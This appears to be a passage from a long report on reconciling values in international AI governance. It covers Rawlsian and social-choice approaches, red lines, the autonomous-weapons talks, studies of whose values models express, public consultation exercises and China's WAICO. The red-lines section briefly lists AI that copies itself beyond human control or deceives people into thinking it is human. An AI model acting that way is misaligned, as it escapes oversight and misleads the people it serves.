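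Critics had attacked Rawls's veil of ignorance long before anyone applied it to AI. Ronald Dworkin pointed out in 1973 that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind people, because they never actually agreed to it. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people choosing without knowing their own position would maximise average welfare, even if the worst off fared somewhat worse.

In 2023, Laura Weidinger led a team including Gabriel that tested the veil of ignorance on 2,508 people in five studies. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started from unequal positions. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to have the assistant help the worst off, and more likely to stand by their choice after learning it. This is some evidence against Harsanyi's prediction. But the studies could hide only people's positions in the group. Participants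 still knew their own religion and politics, which are the differences that make AI agreements hard.

A third approach, social choice, combines people's actual views by a fair procedure. Voting paradoxes limit every such procedure, and people's preferences are often inconsistent. Gabriel also discusses a democratic version, in which people debate the principles and then vote on them. People actually endorse principles when they vote for them, so a vote can give the principles a legitimacy that imagined agreement can't.

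However, people can all endorse something terrible. An overlapping consensus among the governments of 1700, for example, might well have permitted slavery. Gabriel notes that past societies accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

In a 2025 article, Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling put more weight on procedure. They argued that AI should follow principles chosen through fair processes, because developers owe a justification to everyone their systems affect. In their view, aligning a model with its user's intentions, or training it to be "helpful, honest and harmless", doesn't provide that justification. But people also disagree about which processes are fair. India would have more influence under one vote per person and Iceland under one vote per state, and no neutral procedure exists for choosing between the two.

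### Learning the other side's reasons

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked in the 1990s what an "unforced consensus" on human rights would require. He separated norms of conduct from the legal forms that express them and from the reasons people give for them. His main example was Thailand, where Buddhist reformers supported democracy and human rights because they were committed to non-violence, without adopting Western ideas about the individual.

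Taylor thought that parties who agree on norms must also learn why the other values them, or each will doubt that the other is serious. The same is true in the care home, where a Kantian who doesn't understand why a Confucian asks about the children will probably take the question as an excuse for lying to an old woman rather than as part of an argument about dignity.

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China applied a similar idea to AI in 2020. They argued that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement about values. They also argued that governments can cooperate on some problems without agreeing on all of them, and can sometimes settle practical questions while disagreeing about abstract values. Their recommendations included translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

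Better translation can reveal disagreements as well as clear them up. If the English version of China's 2019 AI principles had not included the mistranslation "human rights", the two sides would have looked further apart, but the disagreement would not have surprised them later.

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute among AI policy researchers. Some worried mainly about present harms such as discrimination, and others about long-term dangers from much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups keep their different outlooks but work together on selected policies that both could support, such as letting outside experts audit models. This is good advice for researchers, who all want somebody to restrain AI and lose little if the other group gains. States are in a harder position, because a rule that limits one government's AI may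 give its rival an advantage.

### Agreeing on what to prevent

Some people think states should start with prohibitions, because people who disagree about what makes a good life may still fear the same disasters. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A **red line** is an AI use or behaviour that parties agree to prohibit whatever their other values. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Governments had not done so by early December 2026, and the New Delhi Declaration from the February 2026 AI summit is voluntary.

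The call left the choice of lines to governments, but its organisers gave examples, including AI that launches nuclear weapons, carries out mass surveillance, copies itself without human control, or deceives people into thinking that it is human. A ban on the last of these would stop the care home from using the imitation husband, which passes for a human being, regardless of its effect on the woman's dignity. People who think the companion is a kindness would ask for an exception, which would restart the argument about dignity.

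António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, included red lines among his priorities when he opened the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. He said that AI "must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination", and that humans must make the decisions in high-stakes matters of justice, health care and policing. He also called for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

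- Companies must test it specifically for child safety, under independent oversight, before they release it.
- It must not generate sexual images of children, and companies must detect, report and remove such images.
- If a child shows signs of distress, it must stop and connect the child to human support.

The rule about sexual images is much clearer than the one about dignity, although both are prohibitions. An inspector can ask a model for such an image and check whether it produces one. Nobody can test for violations of the dignity rule without first deciding what dignity is, so putting "never" in front of a value word doesn't make the word more definite.

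### The autonomous weapons talks

In the same speech, Guterres demanded a ban on "killer robots", the one red line that states have spent years trying to agree on. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts for elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could therefore begin without agreeing on whether they were preparing a treaty.

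The experts made real progress on a definition. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Many delegations had wanted to drop the word "lethal", arguing that the laws of war don't classify weapons by how deadly they are (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The draft keeps the word, as the other side wanted, but removes most of its effect by adding that a weapon still counts if armies can use it just to injure people or destroy objects.

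According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said on the last day of the experts' talks in September 2026 that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended. Under this reading, a weapon is autonomous if officers give it a category of target and it selects which ones to hit. The chair distinguished this from a case in which officers choose a particular enemy formation themselves.

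At the same meeting, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus, on the understanding that the references to "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standards. It also said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Campaigners regarded human control as central to any future treaty, but Turkey could accept the wording because it had stated its view that the wording did not change the law.

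The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September, after Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the deletions, including references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability and explainability. The United States and Russia also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Removing the mention of ethics therefore did not protect the technical and practical safeguards.

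The treaty's parties met in November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the proposed mandate through the week:

| Stage | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", "instrument or instruments" |
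| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and that the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC (2026)). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, but the decision required consensus.

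Different moral outlooks don't explain this result very well. Russia and the United States maintained that existing law was sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, and they resisted new obligations on weapons they may want. They didn't argue that machines should be free to kill. Rawls, Sunstein and Taylor each described how people with different reasons can accept the same rule, but their ideas are much less help with a government that doesn't want the rule.

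### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons also argue that these weapons violate a moral standard already in the law. Under the Martens clause, people in war remain protected where no treaty covers their case. The December 2025 draft repeats the clause and bases this protection on established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

The clause began as a diplomatic compromise. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Belgium and other small states wanted to protect civilians who fought an occupying army, while the great powers wanted to be free to punish them. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed wording that left the question open, and both sides accepted it. Later treaties, including the weapons convention, adopted the same idea.

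Campaigners argue that a machine can't feel compassion or understand the worth of the life it takes, so letting it decide to kill violates the principles of humanity. They cite opinion polls and open letters as evidence of the public conscience. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that the clause is only a fail-safe for gaps in the law, and that existing rules cover these weapons.

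Lawyers have never agreed on whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. In 1996, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But in the same opinion, on nuclear weapons, the court could not say whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use them. "Humanity" and "public conscience" didn't settle that question, so they are unlikely to settle whether a drone that hunts tanks is lawful. The clause is better used as a reason to write a specific ban than as a substitute for one.

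### Disputes inside definitions

The Red Cross proposed such a ban in August 2026, when it asked the experts to prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence (ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)). It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than objects like buses, which may carry troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

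These proposals contain the moral judgment that the danger to a surrendering soldier outweighs the military advantage of the weapon. An army that disagreed could dispute the definition instead of the principle, for instance by saying that its weapon targets rifles and merely happens to hit the people holding them. The Red Cross tried to prevent this by covering any target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons".

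In 1995, the parties to the same convention banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their laser rangefinders, and could keep lasers that blinded people only by accident. Defining the weapon by its purpose made the ban acceptable but narrow. For autonomous weapons, the chair recorded that the experts had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. Their definition covers more weapons, which gives military powers more reason to resist any ban that uses it.

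Even the clearest red lines leave room for dispute about what they cover. Nearly everyone condemns sexual images of real children, but when Japan outlawed possessing them in 2014, it left out manga and animation. An AI model can produce a realistic picture of a child who has never existed, and anyone drafting a ban has to decide whether to include such pictures. "Mass surveillance" is much harder to define. The states that rejected mass surveillance at UNESCO in 2021 included China, whose government would describe its own camera networks as public security.

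Prohibitions move value disputes into definitions, where they can be easier to resolve. The experts didn't have to define dignity to agree on when a weapon selects its own target. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to adopt the other's view of democracy. But they didn't define "control". If an AI system reports incoming missiles and gives a president four minutes to accept its recommendation, a human still makes the decision but may not have the kind of control the two leaders had in mind.

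## Whose values count

Whoever decides what "dignity" or "control" means for an AI system has to favour some people's judgment over others'. Suppose a young woman asks a chatbot whether to marry the man her parents have chosen. Her government, her community, the company that trained the chatbot and the woman herself may each want a different answer, and all of them could call their preference a human value.

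### States, persons, cultures, companies and the unborn

States have the strongest legal claim because they can sign treaties and use their courts to make a company obey. If the woman's country bans forced marriage, the chatbot ought to tell her so. But a government can speak for its people without asking them, as North Korea's does.

Individuals, not their states, live with the results, such as an unhappy marriage. This is a reason to give weight to a state's views only as far as they serve its people. But if everyone in the world had an equal say, Icelanders would have almost no influence over how AI treats their language.

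That is a good reason to count peoples and cultures separately. A language or a marriage custom survives only while a group keeps it up. However, someone has to speak for the group, and the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in the 1990s that group rights often strengthen the men who already decide what a culture's traditions are. A chatbot that defers to the young woman's culture may in practice be deferring to the men who hold power in it, such as her uncles.

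Companies already choose their models' values. Their staff know what the models can do, and a model needs some way to respond where no law applies, as in most of this conversation. But the public didn't elect them, and a company may earn more from an answer that keeps the woman talking than from one that helps her. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that companies with this much influence owe "a commensurate level of public accountability".

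Future generations will live with today's choices for longest, and they may greatly outnumber everyone now alive. Wales has a commissioner to look after their interests. Speaking for them is difficult because they can't tell anyone what they want, and any spokesperson has opinions of her own. AI makes this harder if models help to raise children, because the models will influence what those children come to value. The children's later approval would then be weak evidence that developers had chosen well.

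### A vote that runs in a circle

Even people who agreed on who counts would need a way to combine their priorities. For example, three equally large blocs of states might have to rank three values for cases where those values conflict: safety (S), access to AI for poorer countries (A), and liberty to use AI as one likes (L).

| Bloc | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Safety-first | S > A > L |
| Access-first | A > L > S |
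| Liberty-first | L > S > A |

The safety-first and liberty-first blocs both put safety above access, so safety beats access by two to one. Access beats liberty with the votes of the safety-first and access-first blocs, and liberty beats safety with the votes of the access-first and liberty-first blocs. The majority therefore prefers safety to access, access to liberty and liberty to safety, even though each bloc's own ranking is consistent.

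The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives whoever sets the agenda a lot of power. If the chair puts two of the values to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who favours liberty would start with safety against access, because safety would win and then lose to liberty.

A points system doesn't reliably solve the problem, because its result for two values can depend on how blocs rank a third. If each bloc gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, every value gets three points. Suppose the access-first bloc then decides that safety matters more than liberty and changes its ranking to A > S > L. Safety rises to four points and access stays at three, so safety beats access, although no bloc has changed its mind about those two. A bloc that really held this ranking would have a reason to lie, because pretending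 to put safety last would restore the tie.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every ranking method has some such flaw. Suppose that a finite group ranks at least three options, and that a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow added three conditions that sound hard to refuse:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
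- The group's order of any two options depends only on how its members order those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule satisfies all of them. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle, and the points system breaks the condition about pairs.

Arrow's theorem rules out a neutral formula that could turn any set of rankings into humanity's ranking, but collective decisions are still possible. The theorem assumes that members might hold any rankings at all, and that a rule can use only the order of their preferences. If the blocs' positions all fell along one scale, from strict regulation to loose, majority voting would produce a consistent ranking. Blocs that care about different things can also bargain, for example by trading safety rules for cheap access.

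### One state, one vote

The outcome of a vote also depends on whether votes represent states or people. Suppose two states of 10 million people each want to ban AI mass surveillance, and a third state of 100 million opposes the ban. The ban passes two to one if each state has one vote, but fails by 20 million to 100 million if votes are weighted by population.

The General Assembly gives each state one vote, which stops a few large countries from deciding everything. In this example, it also gives a citizen of a small state ten times the weight of a citizen of the large one. But weighting votes by population doesn't measure what people want either, because it assumes each government speaks for its whole population. If 45 million people in the large state supported the ban, 65 million in all would favour it and 55 million would oppose it.

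The European Union often requires both kinds of majority, with support from at least 55% of its member states containing at least 65% of its population. Neither side in the example could win under that rule, because the small states are two-thirds of the governments but have only a sixth of the people. Existing surveillance would therefore continue, which would benefit whoever is already conducting it.

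### Who is missing from AI rule-making

Vote-counting rules only help those who take part. ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, says that countries with advanced AI sectors have mostly shaped the existing frameworks, while those "most exposed to AI's consequences" have had the least say. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) connects this concentration to rule-making, since countries that depend on others' technology have less power to shape its standards.

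Okolo and Raji write about the "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as ethnic minorities. They object that the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without most of these countries taking part. Thirteen African countries had adopted or drafted national AI strategies by July 2025.

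AI rules written by a country itself may still not fit its local problems. Okolo and Raji note that a Nigerian bill directs AI developers to advance human values and human rights but has no provisions on inclusive growth or sustainability, so it is unclear how the law would deal with inequality in AI.

Decolonial critics think that more seats alone would not solve the problem. In 2020, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that AI can repeat colonial patterns even if nobody intends it. They said companies take data and cheap labour from poorer countries and try out risky systems where the law protects people least. One of their examples was the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's work on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. On this view, inviting a Kenyan official to comment on a finished draft changes little, because other people have already decided what counts as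 a problem.

Ubuntu offers a different starting point. Sabelo Mhlambi argued in 2020 that much thinking about AI begins with a rational individual, whereas ubuntu begins with relationships. Some lending apps in Kenya and Nigeria, for example, have phoned borrowers' friends to shame the borrowers into repaying. A borrower may have clicked "agree" when the app asked for her contacts. Someone who starts from individual consent might stop there, while a follower of ubuntu would immediately see the damage to her friendships as part of the harm. (Privacy law can reach a similar verdict, since her friends never agreed to anything.)

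African philosophers disagree about how well ubuntu suits modern states. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that elites had promoted it for their own purposes, and that it fits small, close-knit communities better. Thaddeus Metz replied that ubuntu doesn't depend on village life, because its central idea is to value relationships in which people share a way of life and care for one another. Anyone citing ubuntu in an AI policy would have to specify which version they mean.

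Groups from the Global South have also made practical proposals. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries have duties but richer ones have greater duties. The forum also asks governments to protect indigenous knowledge. Other civil society groups want recognition of collective privacy and of communities' role in looking after their own data, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, already works this way. It built Māori speech recognition from its own community's recordings, and its licence requires that Māori benefit from any use of the data.

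### What governments and others asked the UN for

The consultation before the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva shows how much the choice of representatives can matter. The United Nations received 1,532 unique written submissions on what the dialogue should cover. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

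The difference between governments' and companies' first priorities may be smaller than it sounds. On the form that the OECD (2026) filled in, respondents could select up to four of seven themes but did not rank them, so "first" probably means "selected most often". If 90% of governments had selected capacity-building and 88% safety, while 90% of companies had selected safety and 88% capacity-building, the two groups would have had different first priorities but would barely have disagreed.

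A ministry with no computing power and few specialists can't test a model for danger, so it may want AI capacity for safety. It may also simply want economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the UN in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for assuming that more access to AI is always good, an assumption that distracts from the question of who profits from AI's spread.

Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. This is much broader than the group usually consulted, but the respondents volunteered, and a charity in Nairobi has no more of an electoral mandate than a company does. Aneja and Gupta note that hierarchies exist within nations too. They want permanent regional forums with their own resources, and formal ways for evidence from affected communities to change the UN's priorities.

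### "American values"

The United States government is more direct about whose values should count. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for leading open models (ones that anyone can download and modify) "founded on American values". It also tells officials to promote international approaches to AI governance that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

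The plan's section on the subject stresses free speech and "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It has no list like China's six values, but its instructions give some idea of what the administration meant. The government's standards institute was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks, and to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points.

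Later statements emphasised exports. In 2026, the Department of Commerce invited companies to propose packages of American AI for foreign buyers. William Kimmitt, an under secretary there, hoped that the world's AI infrastructure would be "built on American technology, standards, and values". However, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, rejected global governance on Washington's behalf and told foreign governments that AI governance "must be local". He offered them American models, "without embedded political orthodoxies", to adapt to their own cultures.

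These positions are consistent if American values mainly mean openness and free speech, which leave buyers free to make changes. But a preference for free speech is also a value that some buyers don't share. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States and a crime in Germany, so a model that treats it as ordinary political speech reflects the American position over the German one.

Supporters of building American values into AI see a contest that some country will win. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who warned that China would give AI Chinese values and wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner calls for models "governed by American values", but controlled by individual users rather than a few giant firms. The best argument for American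 values is that free speech protects even people who reject everything else about America. For example, a student in Riyadh who wants to read a dissident's arguments has more use for a model that will summarise them than for one that follows the censor.

Critics doubt that the policy is consistent or that it will succeed. Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* calls it "paradoxical" to promote free speech by deleting references to disfavoured topics. AI Frontiers considers it unlikely that either country will get far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged for long. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that former US official Saif Khan expects growing demands for national control over AI to make much of the world lean somewhat more towards downloadable Chinese models.

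Americans also disagree with one another. The Biden administration published the guidance on AI risks in 2023, and the next administration ordered the deletions two and a half years later. A developer that built "American values" into a model in 2023 might have had to replace them in 2025.

### Whose values do models express?

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it questions written for people. In the 2023 paper "Which Humans?", Mohammad Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries, and among the furthest from those of people in Ethiopia and Pakistan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −.70).

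Newer research suggests that the lack of variety among AI models is also a problem. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. Someone who dislikes the values in one chatbot's answers may therefore gain little by switching to another.

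The values a model expresses can also depend on the language of the question, so a developer can't always describe them with a single label. Jackson Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, both gave more weight to relationships with others when answering in Chinese and more to individual independence when answering in English. For example, GPT was more likely to recommend advertising slogans about family or community if the user wrote in Chinese.

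Developers also influence the values their models express. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe political figures in the six official UN languages, then analysed how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability differed between models from different regions and also among American models, especially on progressive values. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' refusals seem to reflect the state's values more than the developers', since Chinese regulators hold companies responsible for their models' output.

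Americans also see a political slant in American models. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the models as leaning left on most of the questions. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured what readers perceived, so it can't show whether an answer was inaccurate. A correct answer about whether humans cause climate change, for example, might strike many readers as slanted.

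These results come from models that developers have since replaced. A more basic weakness is that small changes in how researchers present a question can change which culture a model seems to favour, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025. They also found that agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others. The dispute over the Moral Machine was similar, since people's answers depended on the options they were given.

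The studies give good evidence that language and developer affect a model's output, but much weaker evidence that a model has settled values the way a person does.

### Asking the public

CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that too few decisions about AI's direction are open to democratic deliberation internationally. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data wants the UN to make use of people's desire to join the debate (Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Some AI developers have already tried consulting the public.

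The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's adults by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

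About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written. The public's list put more stress on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The public's model performed about as well as the other on language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models expressed similar political views.

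Participants fell into two camps, and the researchers kept statements that both could support, so the constitution left out the questions on which Americans were most divided. The method also gave Anthropic no information about what people in other countries wanted.

The experiment had a small effect on a product that people used. Anthropic credited it for a principle on disability rights in the constitution for Claude 3, which was released in March 2024. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of principles with a long document in which its own staff set out Claude's character and values.

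In a broader exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages but declined or postponed other changes, so participants gave advice and OpenAI made the final decisions.

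The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a repeated survey of roughly 1,000 people from about 70 countries each round. Participants have tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them, which is a problem for anyone who wants those companies to choose the chatbots' values. The project uses participants' answers to write tests for models, but developers are free to ignore the tests.

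Surveys like these recruit people online, which leaves out the 2.2 billion people who, by the ITU's estimate, have no internet access. They also average about 14 participants per country, too few to show what Kenyans or Brazilians as a group think. If the young woman's village is offline, neither she nor her uncles had any say in what the chatbot tells women like her about marriage.

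## What "joint governance" means and who takes part

**Joint governance** means that many states make and run the rules for AI together. The term doesn't specify who takes part, who sets the agenda, how the group makes decisions or who bears the costs. Governments can propose joint governance even when they can't agree on whose values should guide AI. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Spain's representative said that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

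Two programmes could both count as jointly governed yet differ in who runs them, who proposes their work, how they make decisions, and who pays or is harmed. Suppose a group of states sets up a programme that uses an AI model to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Health ministers could run it alone, or with doctors, patients and the company that makes the model. Someone has to propose working on X-rays rather than malaria forecasts. Buying a particular model might require a majority or everyone's consent. One country may pay for the computers, but patients could also be harmed if the model misses their illness.

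### Multilateral, multistakeholder and club governance

Governance is **multilateral** if governments make the decisions and **multistakeholder** if companies, researchers and civil society also take part. A **club** is a group of governments that chooses its own members. Clubs are multilateral in the broad sense, but the table uses "multilateral" only for bodies open to most or all states.

| | Multilateral | Multistakeholder | Club |
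|---|---|---|---|
| At the table | Any state that accepts the terms | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Invited governments |
| Agenda | Member states and their secretariat | All the groups, in principle | Mostly the founders |
| Decisions | Vote or consensus of states | Consensus across groups, or a mixed board | Consensus of a few states |
| Costs | Dues, often scaled to income | Participants' own budgets and donations | Members, though outsiders may feel the effects |

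A country's voting power doesn't have to depend on how much it pays. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, China about 20%, and Tuvalu 0.001%, but each has one vote in the General Assembly.

People use "multistakeholder" loosely. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, fits the strict definition because governments only advise it, and a board drawn largely from business, engineering and user groups makes the decisions. Most AI forums give companies much less power. Tanner and colleagues report that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026. The executives could try to persuade the leaders, but only the leaders adopted the summit's nine declarations.

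### "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits"

China describes its approach with a six-character formula, 共商共建共享, which literally means "discuss together, build together, share together". Chinese leaders first used it for the Belt and Road Initiative, their programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A 2017 UN General Assembly resolution on economic governance included a version of it, worded in English as shared growth through discussion and collaboration. The formula is now in the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

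The formula rests on sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2 of the UN Charter that all member states have the same legal standing. If Laos and China are legal equals, Laos should have a say in rules that affect it, and China can't bind Laos without its consent. China told the Security Council in September 2025 that without a seat for every nation, AI governance would become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", as quoted in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

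"Discuss together" indicates who takes part, and "build together" gives some indication of who bears the costs. The formula doesn't specify how the participants should reach a decision if discussion fails. They could keep talking until everyone agrees, which gives each of them a veto, or they could accept whatever the main contributor is willing to fund.

Legal equality doesn't remove this second possibility. If China supplies the model and the computers for the tuberculosis programme and Laos supplies the X-rays, the two countries can discuss who may keep the images as equals. But China can threaten to withdraw the computers, and Laos has no comparable threat. A contract that settled beforehand who owns the images would protect Laos better than the formula does.

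Companies and civil society have a limited role in China's approach. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) supports "multi-party participation" and encourages AI companies to hold dialogues and learn from one another's uses of the technology. However, China wants the overall system to be "multilateral", with the UN as the main channel, so states would make the decisions, while companies, think tanks and researchers would only take part in discussions.

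### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a major step in China's practice of multilateralism and a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide.

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries joined within weeks: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. These names come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC counted 37 members, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The total had reached 38 by November.

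SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's people. Based on UN figures, their share is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

According to SESEC's summary of the agreement, any state can join. A Council makes the decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council can admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation is to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity" and to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. China's list of six common values includes fairness and justice, as well as democracy and freedom, which don't appear in SESEC's summary.

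The Council's voting rule will probably matter more than any of these words, but SESEC doesn't mention one. If the 38 members decided by simple majority, the 13 African states would need only seven allies to pass a budget that China opposed. If the Council required consensus instead, any member could block a decision, whether Lesotho or China.

The organisation was still taking shape in late 2026, and its leadership and governance were not yet settled, according to SESEC. After China ratified the agreement in November, a foreign ministry spokesman promised to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (reported by 曹 and 孙).

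Outside observers disagree about the purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China wants to set the rules for using AI as its models catch up with American ones. One contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe, arguing that Beijing built the organisation to make its alternative to rights-based governance look normal. Another thinks that reading WAICO as a norm-setting body "might be the wrong starting point".

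The announced work programme fits the second view better. Its first priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and the third is supporting the UN. None of these involves writing rules for members. But an official who learns to assess AI systems using Chinese software and criteria may keep using those criteria at home, even if no treaty requires it. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will bring real pluralism or adopt Chinese-led standards.

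China's appeal to these countries rests on practical help as well as values. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building. A government with few AI specialists and no seat in the G7 has an obvious reason to accept an offer of training.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

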